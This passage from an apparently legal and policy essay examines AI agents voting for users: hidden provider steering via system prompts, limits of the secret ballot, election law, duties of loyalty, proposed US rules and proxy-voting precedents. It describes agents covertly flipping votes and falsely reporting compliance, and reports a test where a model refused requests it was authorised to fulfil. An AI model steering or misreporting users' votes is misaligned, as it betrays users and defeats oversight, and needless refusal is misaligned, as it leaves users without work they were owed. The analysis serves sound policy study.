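Employers and landlords relied on fear to control votes, not on changing their workers' opinions. The miners at New Almaden knew which party they preferred, so a curtain and a uniform ballot would have been enough to let them vote for it. An AI provider can change the decision itself. If one sentence in the system prompt makes an agent vote no on the data-centre tax, a secret ballot doesn't prevent it, because nobody has to watch or threaten the user. She doesn't resist because she doesn't know that her agent has been steered.

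In the Chilean model, a landlord's control over a worker's vote depends on the rent R, which gives the worker something to lose, and on q, the chance of catching him disobeying. The secret ballot works by reducing q. A provider's control over an agent depends on neither R nor q, so reducing q even to zero would not stop the provider from steering it.

The R card from Huerfano County comes closest to a provider steering a user's agent, but a miner knew whose card he was holding and could have left it in his pocket, at least if no one was looking. The user of a steered agent never gets to mark the ballot alone.

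A provider would not need to see the votes to know that its steering had worked. A vote buyer needs proof because people take the money and then vote as they like. Agents running the same software don't go back on a bargain in this way, and the provider can test them before polling day on a few thousand invented users. After the election, it can check the published official result.

A law requiring agents to run on the user's own device and never report a vote to the provider would be worth having. An agent that runs on the provider's servers fails both of Rokkan's requirements with respect to the provider, which fills in the ballot and keeps the record. A provider with millions of such records could sell them, lose them to a hacker or hand them to a government. But the law would not stop the provider from influencing votes, because any bias the developer had trained into the model would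 still be there when it ran on the user's device.

### What secrecy still protects, and what it hides

Users would still need protection from the people ballot secrecy was meant to stop. Voting from home already weakens the secret ballot. Teorell and colleagues point out that anyone who votes online can save a picture of the screen and show it to a buyer. Buchstein calls this the "observable vote", which is neither public nor properly secret, because each citizen has to protect the secrecy that officials used to enforce.

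Agents would make the problem worse because they tend to keep logs, which an employer could ask to see as proof of how an employee's agent voted on election day. A vote buyer might not even need the log. He could pay people to load a file of political preferences into their agents, then check the settings instead of the votes. A person can take the money and secretly vote the other way in a booth, but an agent will normally follow its settings. The user could change the file back before the vote, so a careful buyer would want to check it at the last moment. Rules on secrecy would therefore have to cover an agent's instructions and memory as well as its ballot.

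The worst case is an employer that supplies its staff with the assistant they use for everything, including voting. As the operator, the employer could steer the agent, and it could also punish anyone who switched to another one. A secret ballot would stop neither, because the choice of agent is visible. A rule against employers providing or inspecting the agents that handle their employees' votes could help.

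Even the suspicion of being watched does harm. About a quarter of Americans in one survey believed that ballot secrecy is violated, and Teorell and colleagues cite research finding that such beliefs reduce turnout. They also describe an experiment on a Chinese government's online forum, in which students behaved much the same whether or not the organisers hid their identities, possibly because none felt anonymous either way. Someone who suspects that a manager can read her agent's memory may tell it only safe opinions, and the agent will then vote according to opinions she doesn't hold.

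A secret ballot can make a provider's interference harder to detect. In a DAO with a public record, a user can look up her vote and see that it is wrong. A secret election removes the link between voter and ballot by design, so in the worked election none of the 36,000 users whose votes the provider flipped could find out. Their agents might well report that they had voted as asked. An investigator would have only the total to compare with polls, and a shift of 0.72 percentage points is well within the error of most polls.

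Employers' coercion, by contrast, always left witnesses. The Portland bricklayer and the workers from Mare Island knew they had been coerced, and although most were too frightened to say so in public, investigators could hope that one of them would eventually talk. Users whose agents have been steered don't know it, so they have nothing to report. Cryptographers have methods that let a voter check her ballot without being able to prove its contents to others, but these methods were designed for someone who knows how she meant to vote.

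### Mill's case for voting in the open

If secrecy hides steering, one remedy would be open voting. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for it in 1859 and 1861, though he had supported the secret ballot as a young man. According to Buchstein, Mill started from the claim that a vote is a trust rather than a possession. Because a vote gives one person power over others, a voter is no freer to follow his private wishes than a juror giving a verdict. Mill thought that people who regarded the vote as their own property could give no good reason why someone shouldn't sell it.

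Mill thought secrecy wrongly taught voters that the vote was for their own benefit. He wanted them to vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". Someone who may have to explain a choice must find a presentable reason for it beforehand, and looking for one might change the choice. Mill accepted that the secret ballot could be "the smaller evil" where a few powerful people controlled the rest. But he believed that British landlords and employers were losing that control, and that selfish voting had become the greater danger.

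Mill's contemporary Henry Romilly objected in 1865 that voters who answered to public opinion might just vote for whoever was popular. Mill replied that the disapproval of one's neighbours differs from brute force and makes people more careful to act on their sincere opinions. That reply is hard to reconcile with *On Liberty*, published in the same year as his first essay on the subject, where he warned that public opinion could become a tyranny. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati adds that Mill paid almost no attention to informal pressure, such as psychological manipulation.

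Mill also seems to have overestimated how independent voters were. If they were already independent by the 1860s, it is hard to see why bribes lost half their value in 1872. Bribery isn't coercion, but both depend on knowing how people voted. In Chile, landlords were still controlling their workers' votes almost a century after Mill wrote.

Alexis de Tocqueville had made a similar judgement about the United States in 1835, when he told a House of Commons committee that Americans had little to fear from voting openly and so did not want to hide their votes. That may have been true of many of the Americans he had met, but forty years later mill towns and mass unemployment had made it false for a great many workers. A DAO whose members vote openly because nobody has power over them should allow for such a change, since its members may one day work for the largest token holder.

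Some modern philosophers still side with Mill on the principle. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that secrecy lets people vote on a whim or out of malice, but they accepted that the risk of bribery and intimidation is a reason to keep it. Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys proposed a compromise in 2013. Everyone would vote in secret, but each voter would have a 1% chance of joining a small assembly whose members learn how the others voted and discuss their reasons. Teorell and colleagues like the idea but seriously doubt it would work. They quote a dream that Mill described in a letter of 1854, in which an opponent told him that the ballot would always be necessary on earth, though not in heaven.

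### Whether an agent votes as a citizen or as a representative

In most democracies, legislators vote in the open so that the people they represent can judge them and, if necessary, replace them. Citizens represent only themselves and may depend on people who would punish them for how they voted, so they vote in secret.

Like a legislator, an agent uses power that belongs to someone else, and Mill's idea of a trust arguably fits it better than it fits any human voter. Its user ought to be able to see what it did and dismiss it. But a legislator's open vote reveals nothing about any particular constituent, while a personal agent votes for one person, so anyone who learns how it voted learns her politics. In the systems that Lavi and Schneier and Sanders imagine, with votes on hundreds of questions, a public record would describe each citizen's opinions in more detail than any landlord ever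 knew them. A personal agent's votes should therefore be visible only to its user.

An AI delegate is different when thousands of DAO members have knowingly given it their votes. It acts as their representative, and publishing its votes does not expose any individual supporter as long as the list of supporters is private. There is therefore little reason to let it vote in secret.

Mill's demand for publicity also makes sense when applied to the provider. The system prompt, the preferred sources and the rule for when to abstain are the same for large numbers of users, so a company can publish them without revealing anyone's vote. If it had to publish them before each election, its staff would have to think about how to defend a sentence about the data-centre tax. They could still leave that sentence out of the published version, or train the same lean into the model, which would leave no sentence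 to publish.

Engelen and Nys's lottery might be more useful for agents than for people. Suppose officials drew 1% of the provider's 1.2 million users after the election and privately showed each one how her agent had voted. About 360 of the 12,000 would see a flipped vote. Many might accept it as a fair guess at their views, but if even a third complained, nearly all in the same direction, the company would have to explain the pattern. The lottery would give employers little leverage over workers' votes. In the Chilean example, a 1% chance of losing a rent of 30 pesos is an expected loss of 0.3 pesos, far less than the 15 that the worker gains by voting freely.

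The provider must not be able to tell in advance which users officials will draw, or it could leave those users' votes alone. Officials would have to keep a list linking every ballot to its voter until the draw, and whoever held that list could do what the mine's cashier at New Almaden did with his book.

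## Election offences and duties of loyalty

The secret ballot makes bribes and threats unreliable. Criminal law also punishes them, and a prosecutor has to prove only the offer or the threat, not how anyone voted. American federal law has separate offences for buying votes, intimidating voters and conspiring against the right to vote. Congress wrote these laws for offenders who had to approach the voter, but a provider can steer a voter's agent without ever doing so.

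### Buying votes

The U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment for registering or voting, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Someone who gives ten dollars to everybody who votes commits the offence even without favouring a candidate, and so does anyone who knowingly takes the money. The law applies only when a candidate for federal office is on the ballot. It would cover a city's vote on its data-centre tax held on the same day as a congressional election, but prosecutors would have to rely on state law if the city voted on the tax alone.

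Courts have treated almost anything with a cash value as payment, including liquor, lottery chances and food stamps. Free rides to the polls and paid time off don't count, because they make voting easier instead of rewarding it. Another offence, in the U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), carries at most two years in prison but also covers paying people not to vote.

In *Vote Buying* (2000), the election-law scholar Richard Hasen examines three reasons for banning the sale of votes. The first is that poor people are more likely to sell, so a market in votes would tilt results toward the rich. The second is that buyers would try to earn their money back through government favours that leave society as a whole poorer. The third is that a vote belongs partly to the community, so the voter has no right to sell it, which is close to Mill's idea of the vote as a trust. The possible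 defence that a willing seller gains from the deal doesn't answer the second reason, because the favours also harm people outside the deal.

### Threats and undue influence

Section 594 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone to intimidate, threaten or coerce a person in order to interfere with their right to vote as they choose. It too applies only to elections for federal office. The threat can be economic. Under a civil law with very similar wording, a federal appeals court ruled in 1961 against landowners in Haywood County, Tennessee, who were evicting Black tenant farmers for registering to vote. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop vote buying or intimidation before it happens, whereas the remedy in Huerfano County took more than nineteen months.

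The United Kingdom has a broader offence, undue influence, which Parliament rewrote in the Elections Act 2022. A person commits it by trying to make someone vote a certain way, or not vote, through violence, damage to property or reputation, financial loss, spiritual pressure or any other act meant to intimidate. Spiritual pressure abuses trust and need not involve a worldly threat. In 2015, under the older wording, an election court removed Lutfur Rahman as mayor of Tower Hamlets in London, partly because of a published letter in which 101 imams urged Muslims to support him.

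The British offence also covers deceiving someone about the administration of an election. A provider that deliberately sent users the wrong polling date would probably be guilty, and one whose agents falsely reported that they had voted as asked might be too. But an agent that draws a slanted conclusion about its user's views has hardly lied about how the election is run. The wording that Parliament replaced covered any "fraudulent device or contrivance" that impeded the free exercise of the vote, which would have fitted secret steering better.

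### Conspiracy against the right to vote

Section 241 of the federal criminal code, which dates from 1870, makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure, threaten or intimidate someone in exercising a constitutional or federal right. The penalty is up to ten years in prison. "Injure" can include fraud. In *United States v. Classic* (1941), the Supreme Court applied the section to Louisiana election officials accused of altering 97 ballots in a congressional primary. Although the voters had felt no pressure, the Court held that their right to vote included having their ballots counted as cast.

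Prosecutors tried to extend the section to online deception when they charged Douglass Mackey. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, he posted memes on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Thousands of people tried to, according to Lawfare. A jury convicted him in 2023, and he was sentenced to seven months in prison. In July 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal because the government had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Mediaite's *Man Sentenced to Prison for Hillary Clinton Meme Has Conviction Overturned* quotes the court's reasoning that posting the memes was not enough for a conviction, even if he meant to injure other people's right to vote.

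The ruling leaves a gap when one person can change a company's systems alone. An executive who orders a steering instruction and an engineer who adds it knowing its purpose have made an agreement, but an employee who edits the prompt alone has not, no matter how many votes the edit changes.

### Paying, giving, threatening and steering

Suppose the law lets agents cast ballots, the same ballot includes a seat in Congress and the data-centre tax, and the provider wants the tax to fail.

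If a provider gives a $20 credit to everyone who lets its agent vote for them, that looks very much like payment for voting. The offence doesn't depend on which way anyone votes, so the company probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that it is paying for a change of settings and that users can still instruct the agent however they like.

The provider might instead give its service away in return for standing control. A voting agent that is free to everyone resembles a ride to the polls. But suppose the agent costs $20 a month, and is free to anyone who accepts a default of voting as the provider recommends. The user saves $240 a year by giving up control, and poorer users are the most likely to accept, as Hasen's equality argument implies. A court could find a payment by comparing the two prices, though it could not make that comparison if the provider offered only the free version. Even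 with two prices, the court would have to decide whether a discount that runs all year, with or without an election, is payment "for voting".

A threat to cut off the service is closer to the methods employers and landlords once used. For example, the provider might announce that it will close the account of anyone who overrides the agent's vote on a congressional candidate. Section 594 could apply, though a court would ask how much the user stood to lose. Someone who can sign up with a rival the same afternoon would lose much less than a blind user whose agent handles her banking, post and medical appointments. A warning that the tax would raise prices is only a forecast, like the Westerly granite companies' handbill, unless the provider can see who voted for the tax and raise prices only for them.

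Finally, the provider might change how its agents vote without telling users. In the worked election, buying 36,000 votes at $20 each would cost $720,000 and involve 36,000 people, any of whom could reveal the scheme. Steering the same number of votes would take one sentence in the system prompt. The provider doesn't offer users anything or threaten them, so neither the vote-buying laws nor section 594 seems to apply.

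Section 241 might apply if at least two people agreed to the change. *Classic* is a good precedent if the user had told the agent how to vote, since the agent would then be altering her choice. It is weaker if the agent infers her vote, because she had made no choice for it to alter. Prosecutors would then have to argue that she had a right to an honest inference, and no court is known to have recognised such a right.

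The federal offence of voting more than once may be more promising. Prosecutors have used it against people who filled in other voters' absentee ballots without their consent, and it does not require a conspiracy. A user of a voting agent has given some consent, so the case would depend on whether that consent covers a vote the provider chose. The federal wire fraud law is less useful because the Supreme Court has limited it mainly to schemes to obtain money or property.

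Hasen's reasons for banning vote sales apply to secret steering better than the statutes do. A provider that steers votes to defeat a tax benefits at the public's expense, as a vote buyer would, but spends almost nothing. If a voter may not sell her vote because it belongs partly to the community, a company has even less right to take it without paying.

### Excluding helpers with an interest

Election law sometimes keeps certain people away from a voter's ballot so that nobody has to prove they applied pressure. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress added in 1982, lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write choose anyone except their employer, their employer's agent, or an officer or agent of their union. This rule would have excluded the company employees who marked miners' ballots in Huerfano County, without anyone having to testify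 that the miners were afraid.

The same rule seems to cover an employer that supplies the assistant its staff use to vote, at least for voters who need help. Whether software counts as an employer's "agent" is for a court to decide, but lawmakers could easily settle it by extending the exclusion to any system the employer provides or controls.

Extending the exclusion to AI providers is harder. Section 208 excludes only two kinds of helper, not everyone with an interest in the result, so federal law lets a candidate or party worker help, though some states forbid it. Every large provider has an interest in some question on a long ballot. A ban on interested providers would therefore leave few or none, and the voters section 208 was meant to protect would be harmed first.

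Lawmakers could instead require providers to recuse themselves from particular questions. A company would publish its financial interests before the election, and its agents would return to their users the decision on any measure that could directly affect its costs. This would work reasonably well for a data-centre tax but badly for candidates, since a company has some stake in almost every race for Congress. It also wouldn't address an owner's private political views.

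Handing questions back to users could also shift the margin more than steering does. Suppose the provider's 1.2 million users favour the tax by 60% to 40%, a lead of 240,000 votes. If half of each side doesn't answer, the lead falls to 120,000, which cuts the tax's margin by about 1.2 percentage points in an election with 10 million voters. The steering in the worked election moved the margin by 0.72 points. A better rule would pass the question to an agent the user had chosen in advance from another provider.

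### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

A lawyer can betray a client by secretly working for the other side, without paying or threatening anyone. The law deals with this through fiduciary duty, which requires someone who holds power over another person's affairs to use it for that person's benefit. The duty of loyalty, the part that covers conflicts of interest, fits secret steering by an AI provider much more closely than any election offence does.

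In *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents. The duty would fall on the company because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with. They doubt that courts will impose the duty on their own, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent, and a user has little control over how a company runs its software. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting in fields such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe something similar.

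Their proposal has four parts, all of which could apply to voting:

1. The company discloses commercial relationships that could influence the agent. For a voting agent, lawmakers would have to add the company's stake in the ballot.
2. The agent doesn't steer users toward the company's own products or partners against their interests. Here too the wording would need to cover political benefits.
3. The company uses what it learns through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else. It could not mine her conversations to find out which users it could steer unnoticed.
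4. The agent gets the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. A binding vote would be an obvious candidate.

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that under agency law, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. The same principle should apply to voting, because a single altered vote almost never changes a result and has no market price. English courts accepted a similar principle in *Ashby v White* (1703), in which an Aylesbury man won damages from officials who had refused his vote, although the candidates he supported had been elected anyway.

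A duty of loyalty should still let users knowingly choose a partisan agent, such as one run by an environmental group.

### Senator Warner's bill

The most developed American proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. The bill would require AI agents to act "with a duty of loyalty to their user", according to his office's summary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would also make large online platforms open their services to agents from other companies, so a shopper on Amazon, for example, could send her own agent instead of using Amazon's.

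The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) forbids an agent to act in ways that benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". The reference to expectations is the most useful for voting, because few users expect an agent to vote for its maker's interests. Benefit to "the custodial user agent" is an odd test, and a provider's lawyers would surely point out that software gains nothing from a lower tax.

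Several other provisions would make steering riskier:

- Users could not waive the duties, whatever the terms of service said.
- Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they did and show them to the user on request.
- An agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific permission, and that system would then owe her the same duties. This might reach a developer whose model an operator rents.
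- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would count each affected user as a separate violation.

In 2025 the FTC set the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. At that rate, the 36,000 altered votes in the worked election could in theory cost the provider about $1.9 billion. A court would probably impose far less, but even a small fraction of that sum would exceed what most companies could save on a local tax.

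None of this would apply to most votes, because the bill covers agents only when they deal with consumer platforms that have more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Election offices and typical DAOs don't qualify. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman observes that the focus on commerce avoids the most serious free-speech objections but leaves platforms free to favour themselves elsewhere, for instance in which messages they promote.

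The bill might also burden the wrong people. Its definition of a provider includes someone who runs an agent only for herself, so a hobbyist with open-source software would have to register with the FTC before sending it to a large platform, even though she has the least to fear from a provider. A non-profit political group, however, could escape the bill because the FTC's powers generally don't extend to non-profits. A heading in the draft mentions non-profits, but the text beneath it adds only common carriers, such as telephone companies.

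Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows its referral to the Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

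### Who could sue, and with what proof

Lawsuits brought by users are a poor defence against steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't see a breach of loyalty and that each usually loses little. They accept that a statute might let individuals sue, but they also want companies to report incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent seriously departs from its user's instructions.

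A statute could make private suits more worthwhile by setting fixed damages for each altered vote. At $1,000 each, 36,000 votes would come to $36 million, enough to interest lawyers in a joint claim. But someone would still have to expose the steering, most likely an auditor or an employee.

Proving self-dealing is the harder problem. Goodman warns that it may be difficult to distinguish from an agent's plausible but mistaken inference about what a user wants. The two may be impossible to tell apart in a single voter's case, but comparing thousands of cases makes it easier. If agents' mistakes about users' views on parking, schools and policing went in both directions, but their mistakes on the data-centre tax almost always favoured a no vote, a court could reasonably ask the company to explain why.

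This might work like the doctrine in English private law that is also called undue influence. If one person has placed trust in another and then makes a deal with them that calls for explanation, a court may presume that the trusted party abused the trust. That party then has to show that the other acted freely. A similar rule for voting agents would require a claimant to show that the provider had a stake in the result and that its agents' votes leaned in its favour. The provider would then have to produce its prompts, search settings and training records. This is fair to the user because the provider holds nearly all the evidence, but an honest company could face an expensive inquiry over a bias it had inherited from someone else's model.

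Companies could also accept such duties in their contracts without waiting for Congress. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. No provider expressly accepted a duty of loyalty, and all put much of the risk of relying on the product on the user. Paying for a better tier generally didn't change this. Companies that sell software to law firms, however, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm might lose the legal protection for its clients' secrets. Greenwood concludes that refusing such duties is a choice that the market allows, and that providers could sell loyalty as a premium feature. Users on the free tier might then be left with agents that aren't loyal to them.

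Greenwood also tested whether a model keeps to a contract of this kind, by giving OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini a written set of duties, including loyalty and obedience, and running it through 47 scenarios. Another language model then judged whether each response met the duties as a whole.

| | Consumer scenarios | Business scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Met the duties overall | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
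| Resisted a conflict of interest, where there was one | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The model was typically too cautious, refusing requests it had authority to carry out. Such refusals would be a nuisance in a shopping agent, but in a voting agent they could leave ballots blank. The results on conflicts are encouraging but very limited, since an agent that gave in to conflicts half the time would still pass three tests in a row one time in eight. The model is also well behind current ones.

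The larger problem is that the test put the duties in the model's instructions, so it measured whether a model is loyal when the provider tells it to be. A provider that wanted to steer votes would write different instructions, and a more obedient model would follow them more reliably.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that come close to promising loyalty on political questions. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on political topics, use neutral wording and generally not volunteer opinions on contested issues. Claude should also give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, apart from legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct might cause the company. On the data-centre tax, this would rule out favouring whichever outcome was cheaper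 for Anthropic.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars OpenAI's models from steering users to further the models' own agenda. Steering includes selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts, so the rule covers the sort of slant that the Princeton audit found in ChatGPT's answers. Users and developers can change this default for legitimate purposes, such as practising a debate, but OpenAI promises not to deliberately circumvent the principle in its own products. That promise covers the company's conduct as well as the model's, which makes it more useful against steering.

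Anthropic's document covers power in more detail than OpenAI's. It asks Claude to refuse to help any person or small group gain illegitimate power, and expressly includes Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the action is open. Secret steering would fail all three tests. But the absolute prohibition covers only extreme and illegitimate control over society. Defeating a city tax falls far short of that, so Claude would have to use its judgement. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or people's participation in civic life.

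Having the model refuse is a safeguard that could stop an executive whom no colleague dares to challenge, but it works only if the model can recognise what it is being asked to do. The model could miss an instruction to stress "long-term growth" on tax questions, though one to add up votes for the company's side would be obvious. A developer can also train the model to stop refusing.

Both companies also let other businesses build on their models and adjust many of the defaults. Anthropic's constitution forbids those businesses to turn Claude against its users' basic interests, but a partisan tone can be legitimate in a party's own chatbot. Someone using a voting agent built by one of these businesses therefore can't assume that the model developer's neutrality rules still apply in full.

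### Deception, free speech and the FTC

A company that breaks its published promises may be deceiving consumers, even if those promises aren't part of the user's contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could break that law by distorting its system's output for undisclosed ideological purposes. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington, the proposal generally doesn't cover honest errors, and a company could reduce its risk with a clear notice outside the fine print.

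This is probably the closest that existing American law comes to covering secret steering. The FTC wouldn't have to prove a payment or a threat, or find a user who knew that her agent had acted against her. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, says in its comment on the proposal that the agency must show a material misstatement or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers, but not that any particular customer was deceived. A company that sells an agent as voting the way its user would, while telling it to oppose a tax, seems to meet that test.

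However, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It can order the company to stop, but an order that arrives after the election doesn't change the result. Warner's bill would treat each breach as a violation of an FTC rule, which can carry a fine even for a first breach.

Critics object to the FTC's proposal on free-speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* that the agency hasn't identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also cites Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and suggests that they protect chatbot output too.

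These are good objections to policing a chatbot's opinions, since a government that defines bias can favour its own views. The agency has already linked its proposal to President Trump's AI policy and used it to attack a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems.

Free-speech objections are much weaker against a duty that applies when an agent casts a vote. A court would compare the vote with what the user had asked for, and needn't decide whether, say, a data-centre tax is wise. In *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring legislators to abstain when they had a conflict of interest. It held that a legislator's vote isn't protected speech because the power it exercises belongs to the people. A company voting with its customer's power has an even weaker claim to free-speech protection. Advice is harder to regulate because an honest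 opinion and a disloyal one may use the same words. For advice, a rule that companies disclose their interests and keep their specific promises is easier to defend than a general duty to be neutral.

Enforcement by a politically controlled agency is a more serious problem for voting agents than for shopping agents. Goodman notes that some of Warner's provisions, particularly registration, depend on the FTC being more independent than it is after *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A government that could remove a provider from the register shortly before an election could silence the agents of millions of people, and might choose a provider whose users mostly supported the opposition.

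The bill would let independent bodies certify agents. This offers some protection, but certification would create a presumption that the provider had complied, so a provider that passed inspection but still steered its agents would be harder to challenge. The bill also bars a certifier from getting most of its income from any single provider, but three or four providers could still supply all of it. For political uses, lawmakers could let state attorneys general and users bring cases too, and require a court order before anyone suspends a voting agent close to an election. Rival enforcers would sometimes bring partisan cases, but no single official could decide which agents were allowed to vote.

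## Rules for intermediaries that vote other people's shares and tokens

A duty of loyalty for AI agents would be new, but brokers, funds and other intermediaries have voted shares on behalf of millions of people for generations. A share normally carries one vote on who sits on the board, what the chief executive earns and whether the company merges with another, and most savers leave that vote to an intermediary.

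Intermediaries that vote other people's shares and tokens are the closest working precedent for mass delegation to AI agents. A few companies handle votes that belong to many people, most of the owners never say what they want, and the companies have interests of their own. Regulators have tried several approaches to this problem, so there is some evidence on how each one works.

### From the saver to the ballot

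Suppose a woman buys 100 shares in an American company through a broker. She gets the dividends, but the company's register usually lists a central depository's nominee as the owner. The depository passes the right to vote to her broker, who sends her a form asking for instructions. The broker follows her instructions if she returns the form, but if she doesn't return it, a default rule determines what happens to her 100 votes.

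If she buys units in a fund instead, the fund owns the shares and its manager votes them, normally without asking her. A large manager faces thousands of meetings a year, so it often buys recommendations from a proxy adviser. (A proxy is an authority to vote for someone else, or the person who holds it.)

An AI agent that carries out an instruction is like the broker, and one that infers its user's wishes is like the fund manager. Public rules govern what a broker does with the vote of a customer who gives no instructions, but an AI provider can decide for itself what its agents do in that case.

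### What happens to a silent owner's vote

Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange, which dates from 1937, lets brokers vote on "routine" matters when customers haven't replied. Brokers usually voted with management. Until 2010 the exchange treated uncontested board elections as routine, so directors could count on votes from the shares of customers who hadn't returned their voting forms.

The exchange ended that in January 2010, and Congress went further later that year. According to *Order Instituting Proceedings to Determine Whether to Approve or Disapprove* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, exchanges must now forbid brokers to vote without instructions on director elections, executive pay or any other matter the SEC considers significant. Brokers can still vote to approve the company's auditor, which makes shares whose owners gave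 no instructions count as present. Without those shares, some meetings would fall short of a quorum.

The default for uninstructed votes can outweigh the votes people cast. In a company with 100 votes, for example, shareholders might instruct 24 votes for a proposal and 16 against, and give no instructions for the other 60.

| Rule for the 60 silent votes | Result if the board opposes the proposal | Result if the board supports it |
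|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes them | 24–16 | 24–16 |
| Brokers vote them with the board | 24–76 | 84–16 |
| Brokers mirror the instructed votes | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| A quarter of silent owners sign up to follow the board | 24–31 | 39–16 |

If the proposal needs only a majority of votes cast, the board can defeat it with nine standing instructions, which is 15% of the silent votes. If it needs a majority of all 100 votes, as mergers often do, an uncast vote has the same effect as a no, so the 24 supporters lose unless somebody votes enough of the silent shares in favor.

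### Mirrored voting

In May 2026 the Texas Stock Exchange asked the SEC to let it require mirrored voting at companies with their main listing there. For each proposal, a broker would divide the votes of customers who sent no instructions in the same proportion as the votes of those who did. It would round down and count any leftover votes as abstentions. If none of its customers had sent instructions, it would count all their votes as abstentions.

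The Texas Stock Exchange's chief executive argued that unvoted shares "function as practical opposition", according to *In Fortune Op-Ed, TXSE Chairman and CEO Unveils Groundbreaking Exchange-Level Reform*. That is true when a proposal needs a majority of all shares. But in *So the new Texas Stock Exchange*, the law professor Lipton (2026) points out that mirroring would let a majority of those who vote pass such a proposal. The New York State pension fund objected on the same ground. Requiring a majority of all shares is presumably meant to prevent a small group of voting shareholders from approving a merger.

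To get round the ban on voting without instructions, the exchange also argued that a broker applying a fixed formula exercises no discretion. This argument is weak because the legal test is whether the owner has given instructions, not whether the broker has exercised discretion.

A less obvious flaw in mirroring is that each broker would apply the formula to its own customers. Suppose broker A has 30 instructed votes, 21 for a proposal and 9 against, and 10 silent ones. Broker B has 10 instructed votes, 3 for and 7 against, and 50 silent ones. Together, the instructed votes favor the proposal by 24 to 16. But mirroring splits A's silent votes 7 to 3 and B's 15 to 35, so the proposal loses by 46 to 54. This happens because B's 10 instructed votes determine the split of five times as many silent votes as A's 30 do.

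Mirroring would also magnify steering. If a provider flipped five of the 24 favourable votes from for to against, the instructed votes would be 19 for and 21 against. Applying the formula to all 60 silent votes at once would bring the total to 47 for and 52 against, with one abstention. The five flips would have moved the margin by 25 votes, compared with ten without mirroring.

The exchange withdrew its proposal on 3 December 2026, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 13.003* (2026), so mirroring never took effect there. The proposal's supporters were trying to solve a real problem. One fund manager told the SEC that the present system "plainly is not working", citing the cost of soliciting votes and the difficulty of reaching a quorum.

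### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

ExxonMobil found a way to collect votes from shareholders who usually don't vote, without changing the default for everyone. Individual investors held nearly 40% of its shares but voted only a quarter of them, according to *New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025) by Davis Polk, the law firm that helped design the scheme. Their unvoted shares made up about 30% of the company's total.

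Under ExxonMobil's retail voting programme, an individual investor can tell the company once to vote her shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. The instruction can cover all matters or exclude contested board elections and large deals such as mergers. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the safeguards: joining is voluntary, the company sends a reminder every year, and a member can leave or override the instruction for a particular meeting. Federal rules limit a proxy to one meeting, but ExxonMobil argued that letting investors leave easily addressed this concern. In September 2025, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action, though they did not rule that the programme was lawful.

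The timing favours the board more than the reminders suggest. ExxonMobil's agent submits members' votes after the company files its proxy statement but before it sends the statement to shareholders. A member's vote is therefore already in when she receives the proposals and the arguments about them. She can still change it, but members joined so that they wouldn't have to vote themselves.

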